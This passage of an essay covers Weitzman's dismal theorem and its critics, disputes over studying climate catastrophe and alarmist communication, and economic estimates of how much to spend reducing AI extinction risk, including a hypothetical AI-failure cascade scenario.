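| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

Economists can estimate the value of an individual life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, although Weitzman finds the range of their estimates disturbingly wide. Economists have no market data on what people would pay for the survival of civilisation, and he thinks estimates of that value can at best be accurate to within about a factor of ten.

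### The critics' objections

William Nordhaus of Yale, a pioneer of climate economics, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He examined those conditions in more detail in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010).

Nordhaus finds it unrealistic that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function and no floor, it should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive. The economist Antony Millner later reviewed the criticisms and thought this one the most robust, because Weitzman could extend his model to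 meet the others. But Millner also pointed out that this criticism leaves economists to decide how bad a catastrophe is for a society. Weitzman's floor has the same weakness, because it removes the infinity but makes the answer depend on where he puts the floor.

The theorem also fails if the Earth can only get so hot and the damage at that temperature is finite. Nordhaus looked for a temperature limit in 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together, at a rate equivalent to almost 11C of global warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. That figure must overstate the effect of carbon dioxide, because warming also releases more of it. He therefore suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12C, and cited a proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that such a bound rules out the infinite result.

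Weitzman had anticipated this in 2009, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much harm 10C or 12C of warming would do. In the formula from Nordhaus's own model, 10C costs only 19% of output. If that happened in 200 years, the world would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, the equivalent of growing 1.9% a year instead of 2%. Weitzman contrasted this with a 2010 study of heat stress, in which Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that after 11C to 12C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places that at least once a year became too hot and humid to survive outdoors for more than about six hours. Nordhaus had not meant his formula for such temperatures. But the comparison also weakens Weitzman's case, since he concedes that a fat tail for temperature has little effect on policy if the damage is as mild as the formula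 implies.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about how fat the temperature tail is. Nordhaus objected to averaging the upper limits of 22 studies because, if the studies are at least partly independent, combining their evidence gives a narrower range than most of them give alone. He added that scientists know about the climate from physics as well as from samples of data. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that most climate scientists regard the studies as rival models, and that he would still be disturbed if the chance of exceeding 6.4°C were 2% instead of 5%. Nordhaus's argument on this point is stronger in hindsight, because the IPCC reached its narrower range in 2021 by combining independent kinds of evidence.

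Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. In 11% of the ten-year periods, output fell by at least 15% from its peak. The fitted tail had an exponent of about 4.2, so each further halving of consumption was roughly 18 times less likely than the one before. At η = 2, each halving makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable, so the expected value of an extra unit stays finite. For the very worst collapses the exponent was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, which makes each halving about five times less likely. That is uncomfortably close to four, although the most extreme points all come from Liberia. These disasters also struck single countries while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so they are rather weak evidence of how bad a global collapse could be.

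Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, disputed the theorem's importance in a 2011 journal symposium to which Nordhaus and Weitzman also contributed. He argued that if marginal utility has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. In Weitzman's own figures, if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 5C of warming is 25% with the fat-tailed Pareto curve and 29% with the thin-tailed normal curve, although the normal curve gives a lower probability at 10C. Someone who considers 5C intolerable should therefore support strong action whichever curve is right.

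Nordhaus and other critics also expected people to learn how sensitive the climate is and change course before the worst happens. Weitzman had a strong reply. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that if its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with a preindustrial level of 280. Reflecting sunlight back into space could cool the planet faster, but Weitzman thought this had fat-tailed risks of its own.

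### What Weitzman still defended

By 2011, Weitzman was calling infinity "a side show". He accepted that nobody would pay all of the world's output to avoid extreme warming. He still argued that cost-benefit analyses of climate change are not robust, because small choices about the shape of the tail, the damage from high temperatures or the value of survival can change the result completely.

Weitzman used a rough calculation to show how hard it is to find an upper limit. Americans value a life at about 200 years of income. With greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million, the Pareto curve gives about a 5% chance of 10C of warming. If that much warming meant human extinction, people should pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. Weitzman immediately added that the example had many serious flaws. He wanted economists to present such estimates more modestly and to test many assumptions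 about extremes.

This weaker claim has held up better than the theorem. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model and found that estimates of welfare depended strongly on the tails. But the weight given to the future still mattered under some plausible assumptions, although Weitzman had suggested that the long dispute over discounting might be secondary.

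Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policy, an objection that Weitzman's restatement doesn't fully answer. Even if the expected loss from asteroids is unlimited, spending money is useless if nothing can stop the largest ones, so a government needs to know how much of the danger its spending would remove.

### Extinction from AI as an ordinary expected cost

Weitzman and Nordhaus both thought of AI as a possible case for the theorem. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his list of potential global catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". But extinction is a bounded loss, at least for people now alive, since nobody can lose more than the rest of their life. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or nearly 120 times the country's yearly output per person. That loss is huge but finite, and there are no ever-larger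 losses beyond it that could make the expected cost infinite.

Many experts also put the probability of extinction from AI well above one in a million. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the IPCC calls any probability below 5% "extremely unlikely", yet most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are that unlikely.

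In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes 1% of $10 million to calculate that the average American should be willing to pay up to $100,000, once, to eliminate a 1% risk. This figure gives no weight to future generations and is more than a year's output per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares it with the almost 4% of a year's output that Americans lost in the Covid-19 pandemic as they tried to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

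### How much risk is economic growth worth?

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time, which ends the risk, and keep the wealth it has gained. At today's income, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

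If each year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction, the growth is worth the danger until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, and society should stop then. How soon that happens depends on η, the measure of risk aversion that also drives Weitzman's theorem.

At η = 1, people keep enjoying extra consumption even when they are very rich. The value of a year of life rises slowly, so society should use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At η = 2, people soon gain little from extra consumption. Society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

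Raising one number, which economists struggle to measure, from 1 to 2 reduces the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%. This calculation involves no fat tail, so even ordinary expected-cost calculations can be highly sensitive to uncertain inputs.

Jones also found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Suppose AI doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80. With a 50% chance of immediate extinction, their expected remaining life would still be 40 years. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing. A later extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, allows the economy to grow without AI and the world to pause while researchers work on safety. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks,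 because the alternative to AI is no longer stagnation.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In the 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He makes the following baseline assumptions.

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
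- The average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption.
- Risk aversion is 2, people discount the future by 1% a year, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk of extinction from AI from 1% to 0.67%. With an initial risk of 0.5% the best share is 8.3%, and with 2% it is 23.2%. The 15.8% share falls to 7.2% if spending a full year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, and rises to 29.5% if the calculation gives some weight to one future generation. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The average share was 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing.

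These figures, from the March 2025 version of the paper, fail a simple check. Removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones's policy costs more than that and removes only a third of the risk. At his baseline, spending a full year's GDP, $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. The mistake seems to be in the units, since the equations measure GDP by the decade but the value of life in years of consumption.

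With both in the same unit, the best share of GDP to spend at a 1% risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and Jones's 8.3% of GDP is the right share at a 5% risk. If one future generation is included with the weight he gives it, spending about 5% of GDP is justified even at a 1% risk. His model therefore still supports very large spending for people who think the risk of extinction within a decade is at least 5%, or who care about their descendants. But it doesn't support his claim that a purely selfish society should spend several per cent of GDP to reduce a 1% risk.

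The case for smaller budgets is easier to make. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, such as from 1% to 0.915%. A budget a hundred times smaller, around $3 billion a year for the United States, would need only a hundredth of that reduction. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Jones's assumption about a full year's GDP is a poor guide to the effect of the first few billion dollars, which could pay for the most promising work and might do far more good per dollar. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and expects even a modest effect from such research can justify the smaller budget without relying on an infinite expected cost.

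### Tiny probabilities of unlimited loss

Some arguments about AI are closer to the dismal theorem. On one view, the loss from extinction includes the lives of perhaps trillions of future people, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any loss to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this reasoning would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which a democratic government can't ask for. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

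Arguments from unlimited loss can also justify opposite policies. Suppose one adviser wants to ban advanced AI because it has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying humanity's future. Another wants to build it faster because there is a one-in-a-billion chance that only advanced AI could stop a pandemic from doing the same. If the loss is infinite, the expected cost is infinite under either policy, so it can't be used to rank them. If the loss is finite but vast, the choice depends on which probability is larger, and neither adviser has any evidence about that. Weitzman raised a version of this problem when he asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of nuclear power and other proposed solutions.

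The same reasoning applies to every other imaginable catastrophe. Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman called this guilt by association and replied that other dangers might each deserve their own analysis, but that this was no reason to ignore the climate. He distinguished between dangers by how far existing knowledge limits the worst case. Astronomers know a good deal about the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth. Countless mutations have already gone through natural selection, so a gene from a modified crop is unlikely to take over in the wild. He saw no comparable reassurance about a sudden release of greenhouse gases.

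By that test, AI that surpasses humans is more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no record of how it behaves. But giving priority to whatever people understand least also rewards anyone who invents a new danger. Weitzman suggested that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one should lean towards the fat-tailed one, as a homeowner buys fire insurance when two equally credible experts disagree about whether she needs it. That is sensible when the fat-tailed model has a 50% chance of being right, but if the same rule applied at one in a billion, the most frightening model would always determine policy, however poor the evidence for it.

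In the table of survival values above, people facing a 1% chance of catastrophe should give up at least half of their consumption to remove the risk, whichever of the three values they choose. At one in a million, the share ranges from 0.01% to 50%, depending almost entirely on a value that nobody can measure. Probabilities this small are no easier to establish. Safety tests or accidents could reasonably raise an estimate of 1% to 3%, or lower it to 0.3%, but it is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion.

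A small probability can be used to calculate an expected cost if there is evidence for it. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is about one in 100 million a year. If the impact would kill all 8 billion people, the average is 80 deaths a year. Valuing each life at $10 million, the world could reasonably spend up to $800 million a year on preventing such impacts, if the money removed most of the risk.

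## The dispute over whether climate catastrophe is studied too little

Critics of RCP8.5 complained that researchers paid too much attention to an extreme future. In August 2022, Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ten colleagues asked in *Climate Endgame* whether warming could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and called this "a dangerously underexplored topic" (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Both complaints can be right, because researchers can run the hottest scenario many times without studying how a society would collapse.

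### What Kemp and colleagues wanted to study

Climate researchers had no agreed meaning for "catastrophic", so Kemp and colleagues proposed one. They define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within a stated period of years or decades. They chose 25% because such a loss would be unprecedented, and admit that the threshold is partly arbitrary. They define extinction risk as the probability that humans die out within a given time. Climate change counts as an "extinction threat" if it plausibly and significantly contributes to that probability, even if it would not kill everyone by itself.

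"Climate Endgame" defines "extreme climate change" by temperature alone, as warming of at least 3C by 2100. That threshold is low, since even CMIP7's Medium scenario almost reaches it.

Their research agenda has four parts:

- how the Earth could behave in the long run under extreme warming, including changes that would not reverse if temperatures fell again;
- how warming could cause mass death and illness, mainly through famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals;
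- how fragile societies are, and how damage could spread from one country or system to the next;
- "integrated catastrophe assessments", which would combine all this with other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Knowing the worst case can change a government's decision. For example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to offset warming might improve the typical outcome but make the worst outcome worse, because temperatures would jump if something interrupted the spraying.

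Kemp and colleagues argue that catastrophic climate change is neglected, noting that none of the IPCC's 14 special reports was about it. They also cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, mostly from 1985 to 2013, of which only 189, or 9%, included a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. The review is old, and nobody knows what the right share would be, but 9% seems low for the outcomes that would kill the most people.

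### Counting degrees

Most of the numerical evidence comes from two studies led by Florian Jehn of the University of Giessen. Kemp co-authored both, so they are not independent support for his view. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues counted every temperature written in the form "X°C" in the IPCC's reports from 2013 to 2019. They compared each temperature's share of the mentions with Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's 2015 estimate of its probability if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million.

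Warming of 3C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received little more than 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6C or more had a 10% probability and received under 1% of the mentions. Over half of all mentions were of 1.5C, partly because governments had asked the IPCC for a special report on that target.

The probabilities now look too high. In Hausfather's model runs, the chance of reaching 3C by 2100 is a little under half under the Medium scenario, so a tenth of the mentions still looks low. But even under the High scenario, only one run in twenty exceeds 4.4C. This makes 6C by 2100 much less likely than 1%, so the small number of mentions of 6C is no longer good evidence of neglect. On the other hand, many of the mentions were not about global warming. For example, one of the three mentions of 8C in the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts refers to the temperature that suits salmon.

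The second study, Jehn, Kemp and colleagues' *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, covered about 11,000 mentions of temperatures in all IPCC reports up to April 2022. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2C about equally often. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions were above 2C, and 1.5C alone accounted for 49%. The team also checked whether the mentions referred to a change in global temperature, using a random sample of 60 for each temperature. Up to 4C, 70% to 90% did, but above 4C only 10% to 40% did.

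Jehn and colleagues think the Paris Agreement, with its targets of 1.5C and 2C, probably caused the shift. That explanation also weakens their evidence, because a sentence about how to keep warming below 1.5C counts as a mention of 1.5C even though it doesn't describe a world that warm. When Jehn posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suggested a good test, which was to count how many of the low temperatures appear near phrases such as "Paris Agreement". Another reader objected that nearly every graph of impacts in the latest IPCC report includes RCP8.5, and that counting scenarios instead of temperatures would reverse the result.

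### Counting scenarios

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) counted scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on impacts and found that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 together made up about half. Burgess and colleagues agreed that researchers should study collapse and extinction, but feared that calls for more emphasis on catastrophe would crowd out work on more plausible futures.

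They considered SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high-end scenario. It leads to 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, which they cited estimates as costing about 2% to 15% of world output. Even in a pessimistic storyline, which leaves out climate damage, income per person more than doubles in most countries. Subtracting 15% from that income still leaves people much richer than today, but the calculation can't show that a collapse is unlikely, because it assumes continued growth.

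Burgess and colleagues also warned that exaggerated fears can lead to terrible policies. Their best example is the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries. Sri Lanka's rash ban on synthetic fertiliser in 2021 is a weaker example because, by their own account, the government was worried about pollution.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that their critics had confused catastrophic scenarios with high-warming ones. They listed five layers in which disaster could occur: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. They calculated that if each layer independently had a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one layer would still be about 5% (1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%).

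The distinction is right, but the sum doesn't help much. The 99% is an assumption, and 99.9% would give 0.5%. The sum also treats failure in any one layer as enough, although high emissions do harm only if the climate responds to them. Kemp and colleagues add that the layers are not independent, as if this raised the total. If each layer keeps its 1% chance of failure, dependence can't raise the total above 5%, and it lowers the total if failures tend to happen together. Linked layers are worrying instead because several could fail at once.

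### Extreme inputs and extreme outcomes

A typical impact study puts temperatures from an RCP8.5 run into a crop model and reports how far yields fall. Even with such extreme warming, the reported outcome may be only a poor harvest. The study does not examine whether countries would then ban food exports, whether governments would fall or whether their neighbours would be drawn into a war. Researchers can therefore overuse RCP8.5 in hundreds of such studies and still leave catastrophe almost unexamined.

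A catastrophe could also start with an ordinary event, such as a crop loss. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly chance of the top four maize-producing regions losing more than 10% of their output rises from 7% at 2C of warming to 86% at 4C. In a hypothetical chain of events, such a loss has a one-in-two chance of leading exporters to ban sales, the resulting shortage has a one-in-ten chance of bringing down governments across a region, and that turmoil has a one-in-100 chance of growing into a global catastrophe. These last three probabilities are invented, and the table shows the effect of changing the final one.

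| Warming | Chance that regional turmoil becomes a global catastrophe | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2C | 1 in 100 | 0.0035% | 0.2% |
| 4C | 1 in 100 | 0.043% | 2.1% |
| 2C | 1 in 10 | 0.035% | 1.7% |

In this example, a fragile world at 2C is nearly as dangerous as a sturdier one at 4C. The totals are unreliable, because the real steps would affect one another and farmers would adapt to repeated losses. But a crop model can improve only the first number in the chain. The other numbers are the least understood, and estimating them takes research on trade, politics and war. Kemp and colleagues suggest adapting models of the 2007–08 financial crisis to study how shortages and export bans could spread.

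*Climate Endgame* itself sometimes relies on an extreme scenario. One of its most striking figures is that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. That figure comes from SSP3-7.0, a scenario Burgess and colleagues call implausible. It also covers only exposure to heat, not how people or their governments would respond.

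### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

Kemp and colleagues blame the neglect partly on scientists' fear of seeming alarmist. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues had called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, so their mistakes tend to be underestimates.

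Several cases seemed to support them. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 Arctic summer sea ice shrank to well below the IPCC's worst-case projection. None of the IPCC's projections at that time included the carbon that thawing permafrost would release.

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how scientists can produce an underestimate without hiding anything. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the available models predicted. The IPCC could have given a rough estimate of how much this would add to sea level, or presented its figures as a probable minimum. Instead it assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant, and published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates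 as high as two metres. Several of the report's authors told Brysse's team that their choice was the best possible judgement at the time.

Scientists also had reason to fear raising a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised not to issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic did have an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

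Brysse and colleagues thought outside pressure was only part of the explanation. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party had a stake in it, because a sudden catastrophe seemed unscientific to them. The team concluded that scientists' values of restraint and detachment discourage dramatic claims, as does their fear of attack.

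These cases are few, and some have changed with time. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a check of the IPCC's 1996 report against 30 years of satellite data. The report projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. But it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so the total was nearly right partly because other errors offset this one.

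England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September Arctic sea ice between 2005 and 2024. Some scientists had predicted an ice-free Arctic summer before 2020, which in hindsight looks "overly alarmist". Natural swings probably exaggerated the loss up to 2007 and then masked it. The National Oceanography Centre (2026) reported in July that winter ice, at least, was again in significant decline after two exceptionally low years. The same models can therefore look too cautious or too dramatic over a decade or so, depending on when the comparison ends.

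The main recent evidence against the least-drama thesis is about how the IPCC summarises its own work. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. They compared the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers, then compared the summaries for policymakers with newspaper coverage. At both stages, the claims moved towards the severe end of the reported ranges but stayed within those ranges. Almost none of the shift came from selecting worst-case emission scenarios.

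In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke reports that the shift between the two kinds of summary was 4% to 13% of the largest possible on the study's scale, depending on the assessment. The study compares one text with another, whereas Brysse and colleagues compared predictions with what happened, so it doesn't comprehensively refute them, as Pielke believes it does. A summary of the 2007 report could stress the high sea-level projection of 59 centimetres, ignore the low one of 18, and still be too low if the ice sheets speed up. Pielke also describes their thesis as a claim that scientists underplay their findings on purpose. Brysse and colleagues mostly meant an unintended bias, although Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, did suggest to them that scientists' best guesses were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports.

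### An ordinary path to an AI disaster

*AI 2027* depends on an extreme input, AI that overtakes people at every task within a year. A disaster could also begin with much less capable systems.

Suppose AI handles routine work well but occasionally makes a serious mistake. Electricity companies use it to schedule repairs, banks to screen payments and hospitals to order medicines, and most of them buy it from the same two developers. A person has to approve every important action, but the AI is nearly always right, so the approvers stop reading what they approve. Companies no longer train anyone to do the work by hand. Then a faulty update makes the systems misread a common kind of data. Power companies in several countries postpone urgent repairs, and a cold spell brings down part of the grid. People rush to withdraw and transfer money, and the banks' systems block the payments as suspected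 fraud. The staff can switch the AI off, but they can't do its work fast enough themselves.

No AI in this story is superintelligent, resists its operators or has goals of its own. Most versions would end after an expensive and frightening week. To kill a quarter of humanity, the failure would have to cut off food and power for months, probably alongside a war, and there is no good estimate of how likely that is. Testing each AI model separately for dangerous abilities would miss the problem, which lies in the shared supplier, the inattentive approvers and the missing staff. Kemp and colleagues argue similarly that global trade and transport networks become fragile when they are uniform and depend on a few central hubs. A regulator could look for this weakness by asking power companies and banks to work for a few days without their AI.

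### How to tell which way AI assessments lean

Researchers could test AI risk assessments for bias by collecting every dated, checkable prediction in them and seeing whether the wrong ones mostly err in one direction. The assessments lean towards understating harm if harms mostly arrive sooner or turn out worse than predicted, and towards overstating it if harms are mostly milder. Researchers would need to score predictions about abilities separately, because forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves have not necessarily underestimated how dangerous it is. They would also need to check whether the conditions for each prediction were met. NASA's ozone warning depended on a cold winter, and a warning about releasing a model without safeguards remains untested if the developer adds them.

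Nobody can score predictions of extinction this way, so researchers would also have to study how people write the assessments. They could apply Galiani and colleagues' method to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comparing its summary with the full text and with press coverage. People should check a sample of the scores, especially when language models score claims about the dangers of AI. Researchers could also survey the report's contributors anonymously for their own estimates. If these were consistently more alarming than the published text, that would support extending Shanklin's suspicion to AI.

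Researchers could test for the double standard that Brysse and colleagues describe by randomly sending reviewers one of two versions of an AI safety study, with identical methods but opposite results. If reviewers asked for more evidence when the study found a danger than when it found none, they would be erring on the side of least drama, and if they asked for less, they would have the opposite bias. Reviewing studies, contributing to a report and summarizing it would each need a separate test, because contributors might tone down their estimates and the summary might then pick out the most alarming ones that remain.

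## Deadlines, alarm and what they do to audiences and credibility

Scientists who tone down their warnings often fear that frightened people might give up instead of acting, or that a mistaken warning might make the next one harder to believe. Psychologists have tested the first worry in large experiments. They have much less evidence on the second, although critics of climate and AI warnings rely on it more.

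### Four climate warnings

In July 2017, New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", an article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about famine, lethal heat and endless war in a much hotter world. He wrote that these were not predictions, but that they showed where the planet was heading without aggressive action. He put the median warming by 2100 at about 4C on the present course, with an upper end of 8C. That median fits a pathway like RCP8.5, so he presented an extreme case as the default, as many scientists did at the time.

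Michael Mann, a climate scientist then at Pennsylvania State University, objected that Wallace-Wells's article overstated the threat from methane in thawing permafrost. Wallace-Wells had also written that satellite data showed the world warming more than twice as fast as scientists had thought. Researchers had corrected one satellite record that showed too little warming, which brought it closer to the others, and the magazine amended the passage. Mann thought that stories of doom could paralyse people and do as much harm as denial. David Roberts of Vox defended the article because most people had no idea how bad the worst case was, but neither he nor Mann had measured its effect on readers.

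The slogan that the world had 12 years left came from the IPCC's October 2018 report on 1.5C of warming. The report found that keeping warming to 1.5C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero by around 2050. The Guardian's headline said the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people didn't address climate change, though she later mocked those who had taken her literally. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who helped to write the report, asked protesters to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030. The year was a milestone for cutting emissions, and nobody had calculated that a catastrophe would happen then. If the world misses the milestone, warming will pass 1.5C and each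 further tenth of a degree will do more harm.

Also in 2018, Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, published "Deep Adaptation", which told readers to prepare for a near-term collapse of society that he considered inevitable. Journal reviewers had asked for major changes, so he released the paper through his university. It reached hundreds of thousands of readers. In 2020 Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt published a rebuttal, arguing that Bendell had misrepresented the research on Arctic ice and methane, and that climate science didn't support his claim that collapse was inevitable. In a revised version that year, Bendell acknowledged that the paper didn't prove this claim, though he still expected collapse. Even if he had been right about the ice and methane, he would have needed evidence about how harvests, governments and trade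 would respond to show that society would collapse.

The 1.5C limit came to look like a deadline. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, describes how it "turned into a cliff edge in a lot of people's heads", although scientists had identified many separate thresholds at different temperatures, some with effects that would take thousands of years to unfold. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost and switch to the message that every fraction of a degree matters. The Paris Agreement's limit refers to an average over decades, so one hot year doesn't break it. The essay also credits the target with focusing attention and helping campaigners hold governments to account. A vaguer goal would have been harder to miss but less useful for these purposes.

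### Does fear move people?

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer suggested in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire warnings can backfire because they threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly. Some people protect that belief by doubting the warning. In their first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, they measured 97 students' political attitudes, climate scepticism and belief in a just world. The students then read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world.

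Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes a second experiment, with 45 people recruited online. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", which were meant to strengthen their belief in a just world. The others unscrambled sentences with the opposite message, meant to weaken it. Everyone then watched frightening videos about warming. The people primed to believe in justice were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about 22 people and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many results that depend on this kind of priming.

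Researchers have studied fear for much longer in health campaigns, where it usually works. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which would put the typical person who received one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. They found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, and it worked better when the message also told people what they could do about the danger.

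Other reviewers put more weight on that condition. Kim Witte and Mike Allen concluded in 2000 that people were most defensive when they felt strong fear and little ability to respond. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured actual behaviour. In the handful they found, threats worked only if people felt able to act. These results from health campaigns may not carry over to climate change, because a smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can stop smoking, while someone who reads about the end of civilisation can't stop global warming alone.

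*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly gave each person one of 11 messages or exercises, or a literary passage for comparison. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they offered a tedious task of picking out number combinations and paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

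The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message, but it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also lowered support for climate policy among people who initially rated their belief in climate change below about 65 out of 100. Most participants were well above that level (the average was almost 86), but campaigners most need to persuade the doubters. Having people write a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

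The team recorded only whether participants said they would share a fact about emissions from meat and dairy. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so some people may have run out of patience, although the effect persisted for at least some of the exercises when the team allowed for time. Still, the doom message did best of the 11 on sharing but worse than no message on tree planting, so a charity that needs volunteers should not choose its message by shares alone.

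Bendell defends alarm in *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*. He accuses scientists of assuming without evidence that despair stops people from acting, and cites research that links climate anxiety to activism and optimism to inaction. He is right that the assumption needs evidence. But the link could run the other way, because people who join a protest movement hear much more about the dangers and may become anxious as a result. Vlasceanu's experiment avoids this problem by assigning messages at random, but it can't show what years of worry would do because each person saw one message for a few minutes.

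### What a missed warning costs

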